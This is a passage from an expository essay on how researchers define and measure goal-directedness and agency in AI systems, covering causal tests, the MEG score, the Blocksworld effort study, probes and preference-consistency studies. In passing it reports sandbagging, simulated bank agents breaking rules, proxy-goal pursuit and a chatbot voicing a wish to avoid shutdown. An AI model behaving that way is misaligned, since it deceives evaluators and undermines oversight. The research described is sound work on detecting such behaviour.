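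Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if somebody widened the pipe.

The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse discover this over many rounds, a mouse that is after cheese will start going left. It will also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes it usually slide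 the wrong way.

In the paper's notation, the experimenter looks for a case where

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′))

Here V is the system's policy, W is the rule by which its actions affect the world, and Y is everything else in the model, which the experimenter holds fixed. "Do" means that she sets W and Y herself instead of just observing them. The inequality holds if changing W from w to w′ changes the policy.

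A policy might also change for an irrelevant reason. Suppose an electrician replacing a heater accidentally breaks the thermostat's sensor. The thermostat will then behave differently because of the broken sensor, not because of anything the new heater does. To rule out such cases, the experimenter repeats the change after cutting off the effects of the system's actions. A mouse has no reason to adapt if its movements don't affect whether it gets cheese, but the broken thermostat would behave just as oddly with its output wire cut.

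A similar experiment can identify instrumental goals, which are things a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice. We can then infer that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to the thermostat. The experiment would go like this:

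1. Start with a thermostat, set to 20 degrees, that switches on a heater whenever the room is colder than that.
2. Replace the heater with a cooler on the same switch, so that "on" now makes the room colder.
3. Wait, and see whether the thermostat begins to switch on when the room is too warm instead.

A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater won't adapt. At 18 degrees it will turn on the cooler and leave it on, however cold the room gets. The thermostat by itself is not an agent under this definition. But designers who knew about the cooler would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reward. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy stops adapting when training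 ends. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This gives some support to Rehak's argument about purposes set from outside, at least for simple machines.

A coding agent is a harder case than the mouse. Suppose someone alters its software tools so that the command for saving a file deletes the file instead. The agent would probably notice that its work had vanished and find another way to save it. Whether this counts as a new policy depends on whether we look at the agent's behaviour or at its network, which hasn't changed. Floridi and Sanders's condition of adaptability raises the same problem. Kenton and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in the mouse example by testing the mouse in a separate round from those in which it learns. Anyone testing a coding agent would have to separate learning from acting in a similar way.

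*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on this definition. The definition is hard to apply, though. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies all the agents in a situation, but only if every agent always chooses the best policy available to it and the experimenter can change every relevant part of the world in a way that the agents notice. Such changes may be feasible in a simulation, but few companies would let anyone make them to their live systems.

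### How well a goal predicts the choices

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, and they also took their inspiration from Dennett. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random:

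MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − ln (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy, and U is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how well it serves the supposed goal. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is an average over what the system really does, and Σ adds up all its decisions.

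The remaining term, π_maxent, is the policy we use for prediction. A system may pursue a goal badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, because that policy requires the fewest extra assumptions. The "max" means we then use whichever of these policies predicts the system best.

Suppose a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 90% of the time. We can work out its score as follows:

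1. Let the utility be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For a single decision, the policies we need have the form P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The number β is the "rationality parameter". If it is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, the mouse almost always goes for the cheese.
3. The best prediction sets P(towards) to the observed 0.9. That requires e^(2β) = 9, so β = ln 3, or about 1.10.
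4. The average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choices is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, which is about −0.325.
5. Random guessing gives each option a probability of one half, so its average is ln 0.5, or about −0.693.
6. The score is the difference, −0.325 − (−0.693), or about 0.37.

The score is measured in nats, a unit of information like the bit but based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A score of 0.37 means that each choice, on average, makes the cheese hypothesis about 1.4 times more likely relative to the coin-toss hypothesis, since e^0.37 is about 1.4. After ten such choices, the evidence would typically favour the cheese hypothesis by about 40 to 1.

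In the paper's example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero, as does any system that can't affect the outcome in question. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. Rather oddly, a mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that goes towards it 90% of the time, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

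The maximum score for one decision is the logarithm of the number of options, so a coding agent choosing among thousands of commands can score far higher on each decision than a thermostat with two options. But the scores of separate decisions add up. A thermostat that always makes the right choice scores up to 0.69 nats each time, and over a winter it could accumulate more than a coding agent does in an afternoon. Comparing two systems' scores therefore makes sense only if we account for how many decisions each one made.

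We often don't know what a system's goal is. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues search through many utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. They tested both versions of the measure on CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid where a program must get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes blows the program a square closer to the cliff. As the researchers made the program's moves more random, both scores fell towards zero.

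In a second experiment, the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, and used a program that played perfectly each time. Its score for the official goal fell, since doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the program's moves, the score stayed high. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those squares alone predicted its moves better than the official goal did.

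Researchers can't compute MEG from a log of past behaviour alone, because they need to run different policies in the system's environment. Computing it may also take too much computing power in complex environments. The score depends heavily on the choice of outcome. Any system that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, if we allow "doing exactly what it does" as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. Researchers would have to choose something the text affects, such as whether a customer gets a refund. If the system is pursuing something that nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

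### Effort compared with ability

A low MEG score may also reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goals. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may miss the cheese half the time while trying as hard as it can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about consistent failure.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their formula compares its actual performance with the best it could manage:

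GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*c] − E[R_π₀])

R is the system's result on a task, and E is an average over many attempts. E[R_π] is how well the system does, and E[R_π₀] is how well it would do by acting at random. The term with "max" is how well it would do if it made full use of its capabilities (c).

Suppose that random play in a game yields 2 points on average, and that a model could get 6 points by using all its abilities but actually gets 5. Its goal-directedness is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. The best possible score in the game doesn't affect this result, so the model's goal-directedness would still be 0.75 if an expert could get 20 points. A weaker model that got 4 points and could do no better would have a goal-directedness of 1. A negative value means that a system does worse than chance, and a value above 1 means that the researchers underestimated its abilities.

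This is close to what we mean when we say that a pupil isn't trying. We also can't tell from the score how sophisticated a system is. A working thermostat would presumably score 1, since it uses every ability it has, even though it isn't an agent by the causal test.

### The Blocksworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash), three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The tests took place in Blocksworld, a simple text-based world in which a model can measure, pick up and stack blocks. At each turn, the model could reason at any length before choosing an action. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and every measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Everitt and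 colleagues told the models that they could measure a block repeatedly to get a better estimate. Averaging four measurements, for example, halves the typical error.

There were four main tasks. For each one, the researchers also tested the abilities it required separately.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
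| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and then build the towers | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same, without knowing the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the researchers made the task harder by replacing 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserting a distracting passage from Wikipedia. They ran each task and each separate test 30 times with three, four and five blocks, and excluded runs that a model didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps.

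The difficult part is working out how well a model could do if it used all its abilities. For Information Gathering, the researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a player who made similar errors. Each simulation added an error from the model's record to the true height of each block in a set, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the true height of the resulting tower. The average over 10,000 simulations gave the model's ceiling, and picking two blocks at random gave the floor. The other tasks used longer versions of the same procedure.

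Most models fell short of their ceilings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the difference was too small to be certain. The paper presents its scores in graphs, and Thomas Kwa puts these two models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70% in an undated forum comment, *GDM paper*.

The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, but it built its towers without doing so, and they were not the best possible.

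The goal-directedness scores seem to measure something other than skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but they scored very highly because they did about as well as their results on the separate tasks predicted.

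Models often get worse as their prompts get longer, but that can't be the main reason for the shortfall. The researchers took the three Gemini models through all the steps of a task in one long conversation, asking for each step separately. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

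The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked in much the same order in a test of persistence, in which a tower of blocks fell down partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence comes from only eight models in one toy world.

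On Information Gathering, they also tried telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The first message improved its results and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even the encouraged model stayed far below what it could have achieved with full use of its abilities. A user who wants a model to be thorough may therefore do better to break up the task than to encourage the model.

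One assumption behind the method is that models try harder on short, separate tests than on long tasks. If a model also holds back on the short tests, the method will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. In the example above, a model that got 5 points and seemed capable of 6 scored 0.75, but if it was really capable of 8, it should have scored only 0.5. Another assumption is that the models understand how the steps fit together, since otherwise a poor result might come from bad planning. The transcripts mostly support this, but on three of the four tasks all the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

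The experiment also measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. Developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals effectively. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people, who weigh what they have been asked to do against saving energy. Whether a model is weakly goal-directed or is pursuing other goals may not matter much to someone choosing a coding agent, since the work is unfinished either way, but it matters a lot to someone worried about which goals a system is pursuing.

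Kwa also objects that the method works only on tasks that divide neatly into steps, and only if one can calculate the overall result from the results of the steps. Fixing a bug in a large program rarely meets these conditions. He adds that the best models of early 2025 already scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly show whether later models are more goal-directed. He still thinks the method could help detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

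### Results from 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Blocksworld experiment with 2026 models. The closest study, *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also compared what models can do in isolation with what they do in longer tasks. It collected results for 15 models on standard tests of seven abilities, such as reasoning and picking out relevant information. It then scored 1,451 transcripts of the same models dealing with simulated bank customers, for how well they planned, chose actions, kept track of progress and recovered from mistakes.

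A model's "capability realization gap" is its actual score on the banking tasks, out of 100, minus the score predicted from its test results. Each model's prediction is based on how models from other companies performed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 8.03 points higher than predicted (70.7 against 62.67). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.74 points lower (54.8 against 68.54), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.24 points lower. The predictions were wrong by about 4.5 points on average, so a gap as small as GPT-5.6 Sol's means little, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's is about three times the average error and hard to dismiss.

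Test results were a particularly poor guide to how well models recover from mistakes, which is a large part of what people usually mean by pursuing a goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored fairly similarly on the reasoning tests (69.7 and 74.0), but 37.9 and 69.4 for recovery.

Guo and colleagues also restarted three models from the same points in earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules repeatedly, and more often than GLM-5.2, while Claude Fable 5 broke them only occasionally. Telling the models to check the requirements before acting left this pattern largely unchanged, much as encouragement had not closed the gap in Blocksworld.

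A capability realization gap compares a model with what other companies' models would lead us to expect, whereas Everitt's score compares it with its own ceiling. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have failed to use abilities it had, or it may have lacked some skill that the seven tests don't cover, such as keeping to a bank's rules throughout a long conversation. To find out which, someone would have to test it separately on each step of the banking tasks, as Everitt and colleagues did with the blocks.

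## Can behaviour alone show that a system has goals?

A system's design is weak evidence of what its goals are. A route planner's search algorithm can find the shortest route, the cheapest one or the one with the most petrol stations, depending on what the programmer tells it to look for. Finding a planning module therefore shows that a system could pursue a goal, but not which one. Knowing what a system was rewarded for in training doesn't settle the question either. The video game program was rewarded for reaching a coin, but it kept running to the right-hand end of the level instead.

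A system with no planning module may still plan. Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text. Yet Arghal and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello formed an internal picture of the board. They also cite evidence that language models sometimes select a later word before producing the words that lead up to it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, trained networks to predict the steps that an optimisation program takes towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. When the networks continued from their own predictions, the steps they produced still moved towards the lowest point, though not very steadily.

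Most researchers therefore look at what a system does. Behaviour is better evidence than design, but philosophers and computer scientists have raised several objections to relying on it.

### A goal to fit any behaviour

We can say that a robot that turns left at every junction wants to turn left. If we award it 1 point for each left turn and 0 for anything else, it gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues noted that we can find a scoring rule like this for any predictable system. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed a simpler case in 2000, which Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. If every outcome is worth the same, every behaviour is equally good, so whatever a system does is consistent with it not caring about anything.

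One reply is to consider only goals about outcomes, and to test for them by changing the system's surroundings. In a maze where left turns lead to the exit, a robot that only turns left looks just like one that wants to get out. If we rebuild the maze so that left turns lead in a circle, the robot that only turns left will keep circling, while one that wants to get out will eventually try something else. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to define an agent. In principle, watching a system in enough different environments would reveal its goal, if it always chose the best action available.

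Real systems make mistakes, though, and so do people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much difference this makes. What a system does now depends on two unknowns: its reward function R, which says what it wants, and its "planner" p, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same policy. For the robot, they include these:

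- It wants nothing, and its planner turns left regardless.
- It wants to turn left, and its planner picks the best action.
- It wants to avoid turning left, and its planner picks the worst action.

All three explanations predict a left turn at every junction of every maze, so we can't distinguish them by rebuilding the maze. Similarly, a chess champion might be a brilliant player who wants to win, or someone who wants to lose but is extremely bad at losing.

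Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to identify the right one. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the silly ones contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is longer because it must also specify which of her actions were mistakes. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as with the chess champion, adds very little length.

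Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, and that behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The MEG measure relies on one such assumption, that a system's mistakes are random, which works badly when the mistakes are systematic. For example, someone who keeps putting off a visit to the dentist would appear to want toothache.

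If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, someone who only wants predictions can use either. The choice matters more to someone who wants to help a person, because without any assumptions about that person's rationality, any action the helper takes could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst one available. It also matters to developers who are about to improve a system. If they give the chess champion a better planner, it will keep winning if it wanted to win, but start losing if it wanted to lose.

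### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much such an observer can predict. They assume that the system takes the action it believes will best serve its goal, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions were accurate in the environment where it trained. The observer doesn't know what the system believes about other situations.

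Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. In training, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%. Some of the patients, 40% of the total, have a certain blood pressure. B helps all of these patients and A helps half of them. Now suppose that everyone starts taking another drug, which gives all patients that blood pressure. B looks like the obvious choice, but nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at their new blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two ways the world could work that fit the training data equally well:

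| | A helps | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in training | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone on the new drug, first possibility | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the new drug, second possibility | 80% | 40% |

The AI could believe either, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose. Without any data, B's advantage over A, as the AI sees it, could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, and the data narrow this to between −40 and +80. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, and the treatments worked as well on them as before, B would be at least 35 points ahead by the same formula, and an observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Roughly, we can predict what a system will do in a new situation if that situation was already common in the old data.

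Some of their other results are more discouraging. If the AI knows that something about patients' blood pressure has changed but not what, no amount of past behaviour lets an observer rule out any decision it might make. Behaviour never reveals whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. And if the AI is pursuing a stand-in for the goal that the observer has measured, its behaviour is consistent with a wider range of beliefs.

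These are worst cases, and an observer can improve on them by watching the system in more environments or by learning how the relevant part of the world works. Doctors, for example, usually know something about how blood pressure affects a treatment. The results should still worry anyone who tests a coding agent only on dummy data. If the agent has never seen real customer records, its good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence of what it will do with them.

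### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

The philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that more data would not fully solve the problem. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It might also be satisfied with owning the cheese and eating it tomorrow. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for something else, but she can always divide the goal more finely. The calculations needed to infer goals from behaviour also become unmanageable when two mice each base their choices on what they think the other will do, as AI systems that work with people or with one another may have to.

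Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not a property of the system itself. This is a fair description of MEG, since its score always refers to a goal that a researcher has picked, but the score for that goal still depends on the system. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions.

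Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency as a whole. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for an agent. The observer must decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to consider when asking what caused an action, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" has a goal if we count setting the room to 20 degrees as one. Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a "reference frame" and say that any measurement of agency is relative to one.

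The term "frame" comes from physics, where measuring something relative to a frame doesn't make the measurement subjective. A passenger walking through a train might be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 150 relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Physicists also have formulas for converting one figure into the other. Nobody has yet found such a formula for agency, and Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined the frames mathematically.

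They also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong. The purpose of an inquiry can determine the right frame, as it can with Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction. For example, a company that wants to know what its coding agent might delete should treat the model and the harness as one system.

### The lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that intelligence can't be just a matter of behaviour, since the machine behaves like an intelligent person but only looks up its replies. The same argument can be made about goals, since a table that listed a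 good move for every possible situation would act exactly like a system trying to win.

Dennett's followers could reply that the table does have goals in the only sense that matters, because we can predict its moves by assuming it wants to win. A more practical reply is that nobody could build such a table. Suppose a user can choose among 1,000 messages at each of 20 turns. The table would need 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any real system that does well in that many situations must be using a more general method. Behaviour is therefore good evidence, though not proof, of what goes on inside a system.

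Small lookup tables are a more realistic worry. A language model may have memorised the answers to a test, or learned a habit that happens to work on the examples it has seen. Researchers can check for this by changing the details of a task while keeping its difficulty the same.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues ran this check on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, and also looked inside the model. The model had to get through a maze to a goal square. At each step it saw the whole maze as text, reasoned about it, and chose to go up, down, left or right. The researchers generated 300 mazes, ranging from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15 and from no inner walls to many, and ran the model ten times on each.

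The model made no wrong moves on grids without inner walls, but in the densest mazes only 67% of its moves were the best available. The researchers then reflected the mazes, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them (so that rows became columns), or swapped the starting square with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. A program that tended to go right, like the one in the coin experiment, would have done badly on many of the altered mazes.

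In another test, the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. It may have treated the key as an instrumental goal, or it may have collected keys whether or not it needed them. The researchers therefore removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves were wrong, and 75% of those took it towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes through a maze, the model collected it 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key.

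Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys are worth having, as they usually are in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. One could call this a second, weaker goal or just a bad habit. Either way, it did not show in the model's perfect record with the locked door. The experiment illustrates both the problem of inferring goals from behaviour and the standard remedy, which is to change the situation until the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

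### What the model's activations contained

The researchers also trained "probes", which are small programs that read information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. One probe reconstructed the maze from the model's activations just before the model began to reason, and got around 70% of the squares right. It usually located the goal and the model's own position to within two squares, but it also put them on neighbouring squares, and it often missed walls. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations did much worse (39% on 11-by-11 mazes, against 76% for the first probe). After the model had reasoned, the first probe's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%.

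These blurred maps help explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the probe's reconstruction. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal but mistaken about where things were. A behavioural test couldn't have revealed this. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open part of a maze, so a wrong move can match the reconstruction by luck. Overall, the real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstruction did (87% against 82.5%).

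Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% from activations recorded before. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer plans. From them, the probe got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model seems to have had a rough plan before it wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning seems to have concentrated on the next step.

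A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model relied on what the probes had read, the researchers replaced some of its activations with activations from a maze with a different goal or starting square. If it did, its moves should have changed. Changing one layer at a time, at the points in the text where the probes had worked, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers together, and only at the text of the maze or just before the model's answer. They regard the causal link between these internal maps and the model's behaviour as an open question.

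Even a proven link wouldn't show that the model wanted to reach the goal square. The probes found only where the model thought the square was and what it was about to do, and a system could know where the square is without wanting to reach it.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will ever settle which goals it has, because different systems, or even parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to identify the task from each network's weights and did no better than chance. But weights are harder to interpret than activations, and Arghal's probes did find something in activations. Rajcic and Søgaard argue more persuasively that a system's goal can depend on its surroundings. A mouse may search for something yellow without any notion of cheese, and whether that amounts to searching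 for cheese depends on what yellow things are around it.

### Playing a role

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model is better understood as playing a character than as having beliefs and goals of its own. They illustrate this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can answer the questions without having settled on an object, and if we regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that fits the same replies. Similarly, a chatbot that says it wants to avoid being switched off may only be continuing a story about a machine that says such things.

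Instructions can easily change the goals a model seems to have, which gives the role-play view some support. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models 24 personas and had them play strategic games. The models' play reflected the personas' broad priorities, though how well it did so varied by priority, model and game.

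For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing. If a coding agent plays a ruthless employee and deletes a rival's files, the files are gone, and an observer who knows the role can predict the behaviour. But it does matter for testing. If a model's goals come from the part it is playing, we can't measure them once and assume they will stay the same under other instructions. We should test the whole system with the instructions it will actually have.

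### How consistent are models' preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that models' choices are more consistent than we might expect if the models had no lasting preferences underneath their roles. They asked 23 models to choose between two possible states of the world at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for cycles, where a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The largest models also picked their own top-ranked option more than 60% of the time when they answered related questions in free text.

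Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems, some of them alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But these choices were mostly hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks if the work was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Several models also strongly tended to choose an option because of its position, which the researchers had to correct for.

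A system that ranks outcomes consistently will not necessarily work harder for the ones it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They worked out how seven models ranked various outcomes, and these rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and told them that the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know about the outcomes compared texts written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. The texts for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

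The models could do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort, their texts won 76.8% of the time. Outcomes could also make a difference, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no cause attached. But the models' own rankings of ordinary outcomes had no visible effect. This may depend on the task, as *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when models worked on a longer task that would lead to a donation, how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money.

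The rankings also depend on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but the rates at which they traded one good for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. That would turn a ratio of ten lives to one into about 25 to one, or four to one. So Mazeika and colleagues seem to be right that models have stable leanings, but a precise exchange rate from a single questionnaire is weak evidence of what a model will do elsewhere.

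### How consistent are their mistakes?

Hägele and colleagues approach consistency from the other direction, by looking at what happens when models fail. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Suppose we want a room at 20 degrees. One faulty thermostat always heats it to 22. Its bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its mean squared error is 4. Another heats the room to 18 on half of all days and to 22 on the others. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 4, which makes its error 4 as well. The first thermostat behaves as if it had the wrong goal, while the second is just unreliable. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first thermostat and 1 for the second.

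The researchers measured the share of error that came from variance in several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They ran each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger this share was. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were, if anything, less consistent.

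Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a broad conclusion to draw from tasks with clear right answers. They acknowledge that consistent errors could become the main kind as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing in training. Variance (inconsistent error) is also easier to remove than bias (consistent error) when a system can check its work. Averaging several answers to the same question cut the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. But a system can't average its actions if the first one can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

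These results do not necessarily contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent, because the two groups measured different things. A model can be consistent when it chooses between A and B in a single word and still be erratic over a long piece of work, as people often are. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models' rankings had no detectable effect on how well they wrote, which suggests that the two kinds of consistency may not be closely connected. Together, the studies are better evidence that models have stable leanings than that they pursue goals from one task to the next.

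A system can have a goal even if its results are erratic. An archer's arrows may land all over the target even though she aims at the centre every time. If a hundred runs of a coding agent all go wrong in different ways, it is worth checking whether they tend towards the same unintended result, because that could be a sign of a goal that no single run would reveal.

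## Is an agent more dangerous than an equally capable tool?

Comparing two systems that use the same language model can show what agency adds. In the first, the model suggests a command, and an engineer reads it and decides whether to run it. In the second, a harness runs each command as soon as the model produces it, and the engineer reads a summary that evening. The first system is a tool and the second is an agent, but the model has the same knowledge, skills and flaws in both.

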